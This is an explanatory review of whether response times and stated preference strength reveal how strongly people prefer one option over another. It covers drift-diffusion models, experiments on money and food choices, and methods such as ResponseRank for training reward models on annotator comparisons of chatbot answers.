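In the experiment with AI-generated images, response time identified people's confident choices only slightly better than guessing. It has worked better in experiments with simpler options, such as snacks and small sums of money. People tend to choose quickly when they much prefer one option and slowly when they like both about equally.

Many of us judge how much someone wants something by how quickly they answer. If a friend takes five seconds to accept a dinner invitation, the host may suspect that the friend would rather stay home. Kaufmann and colleagues cite experiments, including bargaining games, in which people worked out how strongly others felt from how long they took to choose.

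Response time measures how hard a choice was. A long response time is a sign of a weak preference only if the choice was hard because the person valued the options about equally. That is plausible for two chocolate bars, but much less so for two long texts.

### The drift-diffusion model

The drift-diffusion model explains why close choices take longer. Krajbich (2026), in *The Drift Diffusion Model*, compares the decision process to a tug-of-war. A person choosing between A and B starts with no evidence either way. Noisy evidence then arrives from moment to moment. Evidence for A raises the running total, and evidence for B lowers it. The person chooses A if the total reaches a threshold at +a, and B if it reaches −a.

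The drift, v, is the average change in the total per second. It is proportional to the utility difference, meaning how much more the person values A than B, so it is zero if they value both equally and negative if they prefer B. The height of the threshold, a, is the person's caution. The random part of the evidence has a variance of 1 per second ("unit noise"), which fixes the scale for v and a. If v is positive, then

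P(better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

exp(x) means e to the power x, and tanh is a function that starts at 0 and levels off at 1. If v is zero, the mean decision time is a². The recorded response time also includes non-decision time, which is the time it takes to see or read the options and press a key.

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with a score gap of 2av. The drift-diffusion model therefore makes the same predictions about choices as the model normally used to train reward models, and it also predicts response times.

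With a = 1, a person with a weak preference (v = 0.5) picks the better option 73% of the time and takes 0.92 seconds on average. With a strong preference (v = 2), they pick it 98% of the time and take 0.48 seconds.

We can combine choices and times to estimate v. Count each choice of the better option as +1 and each choice of the other as −1. The mean choice is then the probability of +1 minus the probability of −1:

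mean choice = 2 × P(better option) − 1 = tanh(av)

The mean decision time also contains tanh(av), so it cancels when we divide:

mean choice / mean decision time = tanh(av) / [(a / v) × tanh(av)] = v / a

People who choose consistently and quickly get a high ratio, as one would expect if they have a strong preference.

### How caution changes response times

The ratio is v/a, so it is unreliable for comparing v between people who differ in caution (a). The table also includes a more careful person, with a = 2.

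| Person | Preference | Picks the better option | Mean decision time | Mean choice / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless (a = 1) | Weak (v = 0.5) | 73% | 0.92 s | 0.50 |
| Careless (a = 1) | Strong (v = 2) | 98% | 0.48 s | 2.00 |
| Careful (a = 2) | Weak (v = 0.5) | 88% | 3.05 s | 0.25 |
| Careful (a = 2) | Strong (v = 2) | 99.97% | 1.00 s | 1.00 |

The careful person with a strong preference takes 1.00 seconds, longer than the careless person takes with a weak one. Ranking these two preferences by speed would make the weak one look stronger. Caution is a confounder because it affects both how long people take and how consistently they choose the option they prefer.

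The ratio puts those two in the right order, but it still makes the careful person's strong preference look half as strong as the careless person's, although v is 2 for both. Choices alone have the opposite bias, because the Bradley-Terry score gap, 2av, is 8 for the careful person and 4 for the careless one.

Multiplying the score gap by the ratio cancels out caution and leaves 2v², so we can recover both a person's preference and their caution if they make the same choice many times. For the careful person, 2v² = 8 × 1 = 8, so v = 2. This is hard to do when preferences are strong. The careful person picks the worse option only about once in 3,000 choices, so estimating that rate would take thousands of repetitions.

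A single choice gives much less information. With a = 1, the standard deviation of decision times is 0.74 seconds for the weak preference and 0.32 for the strong one, so the two ranges of times overlap a lot. A decision that took 0.9 seconds would be normal for both the careless person with a weak preference and the careful person with a strong one. The choice could also be a mistake, since a careless person with a weak preference picks the worse option 27% of the time.

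In the basic drift-diffusion model, response time doesn't help identify choices of the worse option. As long as the drift rate v and the boundary separation a stay the same, slow choices are just as likely as fast ones to favour the better option. Someone with only one choice per pair has to combine data from different pairs or people, or ask annotators how sure they are.

Response times from repeated choices can also show which option someone prefers when choice frequencies alone can't. Someone who picks A over B 60% of the time doesn't necessarily value A more on average, because the frequency also depends on how their tastes fluctuate from one occasion to the next. Economists usually assume a particular pattern of fluctuation. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) identified a simple condition on the distribution of response times under which choices reveal preferences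 without that assumption.

### Choices about risk, delay and sharing

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, tested whether response times are reliable enough to compare people's preferences. In one experiment, 61 people each made 30 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble, without a time limit. Everyone first chose between taking nothing and accepting an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50.

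Whether someone accepts an even chance of winning $12 or losing $7.50 depends on their loss aversion, which is how much more they mind losing a dollar than they enjoy winning one. Somebody who minds losses 1.6 times as much would be indifferent, since 1.6 × 7.50 = 12. Forty-four people refused the gamble. Their choices show only that their loss aversion was probably above 1.6, but those who refused quickly should be further above it than those who hesitated.

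They were, on average. Among those 44 people, the rank correlation between speed on the first question and loss aversion, estimated from all 30 choices, was 0.43. If both measures roughly follow a bell curve, ranking two of these people by speed would put them in the right order of loss aversion about 65% of the time. That is impressive for a single question but far too unreliable for judging an individual. The correlation was similar among the 17 people who accepted the gamble (0.41), but with so few people it could be chance.

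Konovalov and Krajbich also analysed three longer experiments. From each, they picked a few questions that most people answered the same way and looked only at the people who gave that answer. They compared these people's median response times with preferences estimated from all their choices. The sharing experiment measured two preferences, one for when the chooser gets more than the other person and one for when the chooser gets less.

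| What people chose between | People | Time limit | Rank correlation on lopsided questions | Correlation using times alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sure amount or a gamble | 39 | None | 0.50 (19 people) | 0.64 |
| $25 now or up to $54 later | 41 | 3 s | 0.59 (25 people) | 0.71 |
| Ways to share money, chooser gets more | 30 | 10 s | 0.84 (20 people) | 0.56 |
| Ways to share money, chooser gets less | 30 | 10 s | 0.50 (26 people) | 0.44 |

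For the last column, the researchers ignored what people chose. They took the slowest 10% of each person's decisions and assumed the person was indifferent between the two options each time. For example, if someone is slowest when choosing between $25 today and $40 in 30 days, they probably value the two about equally, which shows how much they discount the future. Slow decisions are more useful here than fast ones because very slow decisions mostly happen near indifference, while fast ones can happen at any strength of preference.

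This simple rule did better in all four cases than fitting the drift-diffusion model to the response times, at least when the researchers assumed that everyone was equally cautious. When they let caution and two other settings vary between people, the model's correlations rose in three cases and fell almost to zero in the fourth, which had only 48 choices per person. They also had to leave out people for whom the fit failed, including 16 of 39 in the experiment on delayed payments. Estimating caution is worthwhile, but it takes more data than some of these experiments had.

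The most direct evidence comes from questions that people answered twice. In the experiment on delayed payments, first answers that people later reversed had taken 1.36 seconds, compared with 1.17 seconds for answers they later repeated. In the gambling experiment, the times were 2.36 and 1.40 seconds. People were thus less likely to stick with a slow choice, and predicting such reversals is a large part of what one would want from a measure of weak preference. This test also doesn't require comparing people with each other or using a scale of preference strength.

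The difference remained after Konovalov and Krajbich controlled for how far apart the options were in estimated value. That doesn't fit the basic model, in which slow and fast answers to the same question are equally reliable. One likely reason is that a person's drift changes between occasions, so the same question can feel closer on one day than on another.

*Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018) used response times to predict choices in a new situation. In two experiments, a drift-diffusion model based on choices and response times predicted these choices more accurately than a standard logistic model based on choices alone. The drift-diffusion model also predicted how long people would take.

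This evidence is strong, but the decisions in Konovalov and Krajbich's data took only 1 to 3 seconds on average, and the researchers warn that the results may not extend to slower, more complex decisions. They also note that response times depend on the complexity of the question, the size of the stakes and how many questions the person has already answered.

Even in a simple choice, the meaning of a long response time depends on the answer. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that online shops could look at how long customers take to reject a product, because a slow rejection means the product was almost worth buying. A slow purchase would mean the product was only just worth buying. A shop that treated all hesitation as interest, or all hesitation as reluctance, would be wrong about either the slow buyers or the slow rejecters.

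### Why fast choices are not necessarily intuitive

Some psychologists have used response times to decide whether a choice comes from quick intuition or slow deliberation. In one well-known study, people who contributed more to a shared fund answered faster, and the researchers suggested that cooperation is intuitive. *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) argued that such results may reflect only how attractive the options were.

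They had 175 people play three versions of a similar game in groups of four. Each player received 40 units of money and decided how much to contribute. For every unit contributed, each member of the group received 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units, depending on the version. Contributing therefore cost a player more when the return was lower.

| Return to each member per unit | Contribution of the faster half | Contribution of the slower half |
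|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 14% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 53% |
| 0.9 | 70% | 58% |

Faster people were more selfish when contributing was expensive and more generous when it was cheap. (The difference in the middle row could be due to chance.) If speed identified intuitive choices, intuition would have to favor selfishness in one version of the game and generosity in another. A simpler explanation is that people answer quickly when the terms of the game make one option clearly better for them.

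Krajbich and colleagues ran an experiment in which 25 people chose how to split money with a stranger. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones took 3.1. But people picked the selfish option 64% of the time, and the difference in response time disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option.

A developer could easily make the same mistake with annotators, who might choose cautious answers faster than helpful ones just because the dataset contains many pairs in which the cautious answer is obviously better. The developer might then conclude that people instinctively value safety over helpfulness. White and Kitchen (2022) discuss similar errors in tests of mental ability, and recommend analysing choices and response times jointly, using models such as the drift-diffusion model.

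### Learning one person's tastes faster

The next three methods use the drift-diffusion model to learn preferences from choices and response times. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, studied a bandit problem in which a system shows one person pairs of options and must recommend the best option before a time budget runs out.

The method assumes that an option's utility is a weighted sum of its features, such as its sweetness and saltiness. For each pair, the system divides the mean choice by the mean decision time to estimate v/a. It then fits the weights by linear regression, drops the options with the lowest estimated utility and asks about the rest. Every estimated utility is divided by a, but a is the same throughout for one person with constant caution, so the best option doesn't change.

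Response times help most when preferences are strong. Suppose someone with a = 1 answers the same question 50 times. They would pick the better option about 49 times if v = 2 and almost always all 50 if v = 3, so their choices barely distinguish the two. Their mean decision times would be 0.48 and 0.33 seconds, and an average of 50 decisions would typically be off by only 0.03 to 0.05 seconds. When preferences are weak, the choices are already informative, and response times added little information in the researchers' simulations.

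Li and colleagues tested the system with data from three food experiments. In one, 42 people chose between lotteries that each offered one of two foods. In another, 39 people chose between two snacks. In the third, from Clithero, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with a fixed reference snack, ten times per snack. In all three, the system recommended the wrong option less often when it used response times.

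However, these tests used simulated choices and response times. Li and colleagues fitted a drift-diffusion model to each real person and then had the model answer the system's questions. The results show how much response times would help if people behaved exactly as the model predicts, with realistic values for taste and caution. The system did about as well when it used the whole response time without subtracting the non-decision time. But each simulated person had the same non-decision time for every question, which wouldn't be true of annotators reading answers of different lengths.

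People also differ in caution. Among the 42 people choosing between lotteries, the fitted value of a ranged from 0.715 to 2.467. Since the mean decision time for two equally good options is a², the least cautious person would need about 0.5 seconds for such a choice and the most cautious about 6. A reward model trained on many annotators has to account for this difference, which doesn't matter when a system learns only one person's tastes.

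### Learning when each pair appears only once

Dividing a mean choice by a mean response time requires several answers to the same question, and preference datasets typically have only one per question. A developer could train a model to predict the mean time for each pair, but errors in its predictions would distort the estimated preferences.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, designed a training penalty that is much less sensitive to those errors. It needs a rough first estimate of v, which a developer can get by training on choices alone:

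penalty = (choice − (actual time − predicted time) × first estimate − predicted time × new estimate)²

The term in the middle corrects for errors in the predicted time. Suppose that a = 1 and v = 2, so the mean choice is 0.964 and the true mean time is 0.482 seconds, but the time model predicts 0.6. Simply dividing 0.964 by 0.6 gives 1.61, which is 0.39 too low. If the first estimate of v is 1.8, the new penalty is smallest on average when

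new estimate = (0.964 + 0.118 × 1.8) / 0.6 = 1.96

where 0.118 is the error in the predicted time. The result is only 0.04 too low. The remaining error is proportional to the error in the predicted time multiplied by the error in the first estimate, so it is small if either of them is small.

Sawarni and colleagues also proved that response times help more as preferences get stronger. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the variance of estimates from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward, but it grows linearly with their method, which also uses response times.

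They tested the method on artificial data and on Pick-a-Pic, a public dataset of AI-generated images and users' preferences between them. For Pick-a-Pic, they treated the scores of an existing reward model, PickScore, as the true preferences and simulated both choices and response times from the drift-diffusion model, so the test didn't use the users' own choices or any recorded times. Training with the new penalty recovered the scores more accurately than training on choices alone or using predicted times without the correction.

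The method is robust to errors in predicting the mean time, but this does not guarantee that it is robust to errors in the drift-diffusion model. It assumes that all annotators share one reward function, and the main analysis sets caution, a, to 1 throughout. If caution has some other constant value, the method learns v/a, which is harmless. But if annotators were twice as careful with medical questions (a = 2) as with jokes (a = 1), and their preference was equally strong in both cases (v = 2), the method would learn a score gap of 1 for the medical answers and 2 for the jokes. A chatbot trained on those scores would treat a good medical answer as less of an improvement than a good joke, because annotators had checked it more carefully.

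### Learning from people who disagree

Neither of those methods deals with annotators who want different things. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate a group's average preference when each person is anonymous and may answer only one question.

Suppose everyone has a = 1. Half the group strongly prefers A (v = 2), and the other half slightly prefers B (v = −0.5). The first half picks A 98% of the time and the second half 27% of the time, so A gets about 63% of all choices. In a Bradley-Terry model with a = 1, a share of 63% implies v = 0.26, but the true average is (2 − 0.5) / 2 = 0.75. Collecting more choices makes the estimate of 0.26 more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 0.75.

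Choices underestimate the average because they can't show much of the difference between a strong preference and a very strong one. They can even favour the wrong option. If only a quarter of the group strongly prefers A and the rest slightly prefer B, the average is still positive, at 0.125, but A gets just 45% of the choices, which implies −0.11. (Whether a developer should follow the average is an ethical question. Majority voting gives everyone an equal say, whereas an average gives more influence to people who feel strongly.)

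Dividing the group's mean choice by its mean response time gives 0.36 in the half-and-half example, but the right answer is 0.75. Echenique and colleagues instead multiply each choice, coded as +1 or −1, by a weight that depends on its response time. They derived the only smooth weighting for which a person's weighted choice equals their v on average, whatever v is. With a = 1, the weight is 3 for a choice that took 0.25 seconds, about 1 for 0.5 seconds, 0.16 for 1 second and almost zero for 2 seconds. Averaging the weighted choices over a large enough group gives 0.75. The method also estimates a from the response times, assuming everyone has the same caution.

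In simulations with up to a million choices, the error of the choice-only estimate stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the new method's error kept falling. The researchers then tested the new method on real response times from 98 people, who had made 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money today and a larger sum after a delay of one day to a year. They used each person's choices to estimate that person's preferences, then averaged the estimates to get a target. Then they drew anonymous samples from the pooled data and checked how closely each method matched the target.

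With 5,000 choices, the new method reached a cosine similarity of about 0.998, where 1 means that the estimate gives money and delay the same relative importance as the target does. Estimates from choices alone levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994. The angular errors are about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees, respectively. The improvement is real but small, and the target is itself imperfect because it comes from Bradley-Terry estimates, which measure 2av and so give more cautious people more weight in the average.

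In *Who Likes It More?*, Alos Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) similarly use response times in surveys to find out what groups prefer and to correct for biases in how people respond.

Of these three learning methods, only Echenique and colleagues' has been tried on recorded times, and it relies heavily on the assumption that people are equally cautious. A choice made in 1 second should get a weight of 0.16 if the person is careless (a = 1) and 1.5 if the person is careful (a = 2). The researchers show that when people differ in caution, the method's estimate converges on the caution of the least cautious people in the group. In a mix of these two types, the method would treat everyone as careless, so the careful person's choice would get about a tenth of the weight it should. The quickest answers would have the most influence, and in paid annotation some of those may come from people who aren't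 reading.

Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that such differences are "not harmless". They suggest estimating caution separately for each type of task, annotation interface or group of annotators. Kaufmann and colleagues similarly make comparisons within groups. Grouping by task alone is unlikely to be enough, since caution varied more than threefold among the 42 people, who were all doing the same task.

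## Response time when annotators compare chatbot answers

People choosing between snacks or small sums of money usually decide within about 3 seconds. Comparing chatbot answers takes much longer. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators needed 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a difficult question about a document. A strong preference may still make annotators quicker, but a developer would have to detect that effect within about seven minutes of reading and checking.

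### Reading time inside response time

People read non-fiction at about 238 words per minute, or 4 words per second. If one pair of answers has 60 more words than another, reading it in full takes about 15 seconds longer. In the earlier drift-diffusion example, the careless person decided 0.44 seconds faster with a strong preference than with a weak one, so 60 extra words would affect response time about 34 times as much. Even for the careful person, the difference was about 2 seconds.

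Hui and Berberich (2021), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, tried to time reading and deciding separately. They asked crowdworkers which of two web pages was more relevant to a search. The workers had to click a button to see the answer options, and the researchers counted the time before the click as reading and the time after it as judging. The average total was 34.17 seconds, of which judging took 1.79. The middle half of the total times ranged from about 18 to 41 seconds, while the middle half of the judging times ranged from 1.24 to 1.58. Most workers had probably decided while reading, before they clicked the button, so the judging time may be little more than the time it takes to move a mouse. This overlap makes it hard to isolate decision time by subtracting reading time from the total.

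Annotators also skim. In *Howzat?* (2024), programming teachers compared pairs of hints for students who were stuck. They took 28 seconds to compare hints totaling 100 words and 46 seconds for hints totaling 500. Reading 500 words at normal speed would take 126 seconds. The teachers saw some hints more than once, and they could reject a very long hint without finishing it because no student would finish it either. At their pace, 60 extra words added only 2.7 seconds, which is still six times the 0.44 seconds in the example.

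Length can have an even weaker effect. In *Hear Me Out* (2023), people judged whether a passage was relevant to a question. Longer written passages took more time on average, but the differences weren't statistically significant. Someone looking for a relevant sentence can stop when they find it, whereas an annotator choosing the better of two answers has more reason to keep reading.

Some theoretical work excludes reading time from response time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) models a person comparing two AI responses and defines response time as the time accumulating evidence takes to reach a threshold. Its mathematical results would apply to an annotator's logged times only if someone could first subtract the time spent reading.

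### How ResponseRank works

ResponseRank, which ranks each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest, is designed to handle some of these problems. For chatbot answers, Kaufmann and colleagues also grouped the comparisons into eight ranges of text length. Only the order within a group matters, so a comparison interrupted by a lunch break does no more damage than one that took slightly longer than usual.

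The researchers illustrate the ranking with four comparisons. The score gaps in the table (the preferred response's score minus the other's) are examples of what the reward model might learn.

| Response time | Score gap |
|---|---|
| 1.2 s | 1.7 |
| 1.7 s | 1.0 |
| 1.7 s | 0.9 |
| 2.3 s | 0.5 |
| Anchor (no response time) | 0 |

The anchor is an artificial entry at the bottom of every ranking, with a gap fixed at zero. Training pushes the other gaps above it, which means that the preferred response should always get the higher score. (The two comparisons that took 1.7 seconds are tied. In practice, the method places ties in separate rankings.)

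To train on a ranking, ResponseRank uses the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer lists. It imagines filling the ranking from the top, with each remaining entry's chance of being next proportional to e^gap. For the fastest and slowest comparisons in the table, plus the anchor, the probability of the correct order is

e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.67 × 0.62 = 0.42

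The penalty is 0.87, the negative logarithm of the probability. If the reward model reversed the gaps, with 0.5 for the fast choice and 1.7 for the slow one, the probability would fall to 0.17 and the penalty would rise to 1.76. The ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty would be 0.64 in both cases, because it doesn't depend on which choice was faster. When a group contains only one comparison, ResponseRank gives the same penalty as Bradley-Terry.

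Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on artificial items with simulated choices and response times. They gave each group of comparisons its own speed, as if each group came from a different annotator. ResponseRank needed 61 to 83% of the data to match a Bradley-Terry model trained on all of it.

In simulations with response times from a drift-diffusion model and the full training data, ResponseRank predicted 77.7% of new choices correctly, compared with 76.3% for Bradley-Terry. Its accuracy fell to 67.2% when the researchers shuffled the response times as a control, so the information in those times mattered. Grouping the comparisons also mattered, since accuracy was only 69.9% when the researchers ranked them all together.

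These results show that the method works if faster choices reflect stronger preferences within each group. But the simulated annotators had nothing to read. In the drift-diffusion version, the non-decision time was 0.3 seconds for every comparison before the researchers applied the group's speed.

### Results on MultiPref

The test with real annotators used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 pairs of chatbot responses. Its 227 annotators produced four annotations per pair, two from people with a graduate degree in a relevant subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. Kaufmann and colleagues removed very long responses and randomly kept one annotation per pair for training, as in an ordinary preference dataset.

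They compared response time with two other signals of preference strength. Stated strength was whether the annotator called the preference clear or slight. Agreement was measured across the four annotators, with a slight preference counting half as much as a clear one. They also ran a version with random rankings. The table shows scores on two public benchmarks for reward models, averaged over 30 training runs.

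| Signal used to rank comparisons | RewardBench 2 | Original RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (Bradley-Terry) | 52.6% | 78.4% |
| Random | 47.7% | 76.3% |
| Response time | 47.2% | 74.0% |
| Stated strength | 53.2% | 79.2% |
| Annotator agreement | 55.6% | 80.0% |

Response time was no better than random rankings, and using it lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 5.4 points. A developer can't add response times and count on training to ignore them if they are useless. ResponseRank treats their order as information about preference strength, so if the order is meaningless, the reward model learns meaningless differences.

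On new pairs from MultiPref itself, accuracy was 72.4% with response time and 70.9% for Bradley-Terry, but the gain probably came from reducing overfitting. Random rankings reached 72.2%, and Bradley-Terry reached 74.2% when the researchers trained it for two passes through the data instead of three. Without the random control, the researchers could easily have concluded that response times contained useful information about preferences.

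Stated strength improved the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.414). Agreement improved it by 3.0 points, and with agreement the method matched Bradley-Terry's final score using about 30% fewer pairs. But measuring agreement took four annotators per pair, so the method didn't reduce the amount of annotation needed. Unlike response time, agreement records what several people endorsed, so it is less surprising that it is related to how good a response is.

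### Why the signal was so weak

Kaufmann and colleagues used agreement as a stand-in for true preference strength and correlated it with response time and text length. A negative correlation means that agreement was lower when choices were slower or texts were longer.

| Correlation | Value |
|---|---|
| Response time and length, for the same annotator | +0.47 |
| Response time and agreement, across all annotators | −0.05 |
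| Response time and agreement, for the same annotator | −0.08 |
| Response time and agreement, for the same annotator and similar lengths | −0.05 |
| Length and agreement, for the same annotator | −0.07 |

The correlation of −0.08 has the expected sign but is tiny. If both measures roughly followed a bell curve, the faster of two choices by the same annotator would have the higher agreement about 53% of the time. In Konovalov and Krajbich's experiment, ranking people by how quickly they refused a gamble put them in the right order about 65% of the time.

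Part of even this small correlation comes from length, because annotators took longer over long texts and agreed slightly less about them. Comparing only texts of similar length weakened the correlation to −0.05. But grouping the texts more strictly, into 32 length ranges, left 42% of comparisons alone in their group, so their response times couldn't affect training.

The researchers suspect that the annotation form caused this. MultiPref's annotators also had to rate the responses on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, say how strong their preference was and give reasons, and the recorded time covers all of this. Their explanation is reasonable, particularly if some verdicts require filling in more of the form than others. In *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (2023), people rating AI answers had to point out specific problems whenever they gave a low score,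 and low scores took longer. But even among the higher scores, which didn't require this, better ratings took less time.

The results from CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that the form isn't the main problem. Their annotators took 455 seconds when they also had to highlight passages and tick reasons for liking or disliking them, only 9% longer than for a plain choice. A shorter form would still leave about seven minutes of reading and comparing. If the extra questions had added the same 36 seconds to every comparison, they wouldn't have affected ResponseRank, which uses only the order of response times.

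Reading is therefore the more likely explanation for most of the time, but with a correlation of 0.47, text length explains only about a fifth of the variation (0.47² = 0.22). The rest could come from difficult passages, facts that needed checking, interruptions or the form, and we can't separate them because MultiPref has only a total time for each annotation. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend trying datasets with a simple choice and no other questions. This would be a fairer test, but I would be surprised if it made response time a strong signal while the texts still differed in length and difficulty.

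### Repeating the same question

Researchers can control for text length by asking people the same question more than once. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) did this with written moral dilemmas. For the three most controversial dilemmas, answers that differed from a person's usual choice took significantly longer than answers that matched it. Konovalov and Krajbich found the same pattern when people reversed their choices about money, which suggests that the link between hesitation and weak preference still holds for written material.

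Familiarity could explain part of the result, since people may read more slowly and have less settled views when they first see a dilemma. The researchers also grouped all the repeated answers by response time and found no significant difference in stability between the groups.

MultiPref would allow a similar comparison, because four people read each pair of responses. A researcher could adjust for each annotator's usual speed and check whether those who took unusually long over a pair had weaker preferences than the others who read it. Kaufmann and colleagues kept only one annotation per pair for training, so they always ranked times on different texts.

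### Using speed to detect careless annotators

Developers more often use response time to decide whose labels to keep. Ghafouri and colleagues advise teams to monitor completion times and review unusually fast annotations. Survey researchers do something similar. *The Quick and the Careless* (Bowling, Huang and colleagues, 2021) examined time spent per page as a measure of "insufficient effort responding". Interpreting response time as a sign of care is more modest than interpreting it as a sign of preference strength, since care is itself a kind of effort.

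Filtering by speed also conflicts with ResponseRank. If an annotator chooses between two long answers in three seconds, ResponseRank treats the choice as a strong preference, while a speed filter treats it as a sign that the annotator didn't read the answers. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked response times without grouping them by annotator, the resulting reward model did worse on MultiPref than one trained on random rankings, possibly because habitually fast annotators gave poor labels that the method treated as strong preferences.

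Very fast work tends to be worse. In *Integrating Crowdsourcing and Active Learning for Classification of Work-Life Events from Tweets* (2020), annotation quality was significantly lower when workers spent less than 90 seconds on a task, but time beyond that made no difference. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found lower accuracy among both the fastest and the slowest judgements. The relationship also varied by item, with slower workers more accurate on some, less accurate on others, and about as accurate on the rest.

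Between the extremes of response time, slower work is at most slightly better. *Much Ado About Time* (2016) studied workers who labelled what happened in videos. Those who took longer found somewhat more of the correct labels (a correlation of 0.227), but the labels they chose were hardly more likely to be right (0.036). In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023), people who spent longer labelling images were more accurate on average. But financial incentives increased both time and accuracy, so some of the link may come from motivation.

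*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports that people checking labels suggested by an AI system spent an average of 55 seconds on items they got right and the same average time on items they got wrong. Across quartiles of annotation time, however, longer times were associated with higher accuracy, but also with more unnecessary corrections.

Annotators often get faster just through practice. The teachers in *Howzat?* took about 75 seconds on their first comparison and around 20 by the end, and the faster teachers agreed with their colleagues as much as the slower ones did. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under 9. Their agreement held steady during the biggest increase in speed and fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off, so a filter for sudden acceleration would have flagged the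 wrong batch.

Choosing a cut-off is also difficult. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of image and video ratings, uses minimum times of 10 seconds for an image and 30 seconds for a video, which its researchers set by doing the task themselves. A single minimum is less suitable for text. At 4 words per second, an honest annotator can read a 60-word pair of answers in 15 seconds, so a 30-second minimum would reject good work. It would also accept someone who spent 35 seconds on a 600-word pair, which takes 150 seconds to read.

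A minimum response time that depends on length would be better, but it could still exclude people who read quickly or have good reason to stop early. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), which tracked annotators' mouse movements as they read pairs of chatbot responses, notes that annotators may reasonably choose after seeing few of the words if one response is far too long.

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) shows how hard it is to judge a fast annotator. Each annotator compared 60 pairs of stories, with each story about 500 words long, and their median times ranged from 108 to 418 seconds per pair. The fastest annotator was reading more than 9 words per second, even if rating the stories on six dimensions took no time. The researchers kept this annotator's data because the annotator was a professional reader who worked at a steady pace, and because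 removing the data changed the overall results by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points.

That last reason is weaker than it sounds. There were seven annotators, so removing one changes the average by only a seventh of the difference between that person and the rest. A change of 1.9 points means the fast reader's results differed from the others' by about 13 points on that measure. With 60 pairs, a difference that large could come from chance, unusual taste or careless reading. A preference between two stories can't be checked against a correct answer, as the labels in the labelling tasks could.

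Asking annotators to explain their choices gives a developer more information. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes the Community Alignment dataset, whose annotators had to justify 28% of their choices in writing during the main phase. The researchers audited these explanations and removed people who repeatedly gave poor ones, pasted in text or appeared to have used AI to write them. Over the whole project, they removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several quality checks.

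## Annotator confidence and stated preference strength

A developer can ask annotators how strong their preference is instead of inferring it from time spent. But a scale that runs from "slightly better" to "much better" can reflect three different things: how much better one answer is, how sure the annotator is that it is better, and how easy the judgement felt.

### Strength, certainty and ease

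Suppose an annotator compares two equally polished proofs of the same theorem. One is correct, but the other divides by a quantity that could be zero. The difference in quality is large because the error invalidates the proof, yet an annotator who only half suspects the error won't be sure which proof is better. In a second pair, the answers are identical except that one has a typo. The difference in quality is tiny, but nobody would doubt which answer is better.

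| Pair | How much better | How sure | How easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof and subtly wrong proof | A lot | Not very | Hard |
| Clean answer and the same answer with a typo | Barely | Almost certain | Easy |

An annotator who thinks the scale measures strength of preference will give the higher rating to the proofs, while one who thinks it measures certainty will give it to the typo. People are usually more certain of judgments they find easy, but those judgments aren't always right. An annotator who misses the error in the wrong proof may find that proof easier to follow and choose it confidently.

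### The margin in Llama 2 and Llama 3

*Llama 2* (2023) put preference strength and certainty on one scale. Annotators chose between two responses and then rated their choice as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better/ unsure". The last label covers both an annotator who sees that two answers are equally good and one who can't tell which of two very different answers is right.

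The rating set the size of the margin, m, that the developers subtracted from the score gap in training:

penalty = −log sigmoid(r_w − r_l − m)

Here r_w is the score of the preferred response, r_l is the score of the other, and sigmoid is the Bradley-Terry formula that turns a score gap into a probability. With a score gap of 0.5, the penalty is 0.47 if m = 0 and 0.97 if m = 1. The label "Negligibly better/ unsure" always had a margin of 0, so if an unsure annotator gave the proofs that label, training would treat them as nearly equal.

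The developers tried two sets of margins and measured how often the reward model agreed with annotators' choices on new comparisons about helpfulness.

| Margins, from the strongest rating to the weakest | "Significantly better" pairs | "Negligibly better/ unsure" pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 54.5% | 62.5% |
| 1, 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 80.4% | 55.0% | 63.0% |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 80.7% | 54.3% | 62.9% |

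The best overall gain was half a percentage point. The developers had set aside 1,000 test comparisons from each of 14 batches of data. Even if all 14,000 were used, each overall accuracy would have a standard error of about 0.4 points, so some of that gain may be luck. The margins also pushed the reward model's scores towards two extremes, which the developers flagged as a possible problem for reinforcement learning.

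Annotators used the "unsure" label much more over time. *Llama 2* attributes this to better chatbots, which more often produced two equally good answers. But the developers had also asked annotators to write increasingly complex prompts, and the average response grew from 159 to 259 tokens between the first batch and the last. Longer answers to harder questions would leave annotators unsure more often even if the answers still differed a lot in quality, and the label doesn't distinguish equally good answers from ones that are hard to compare.

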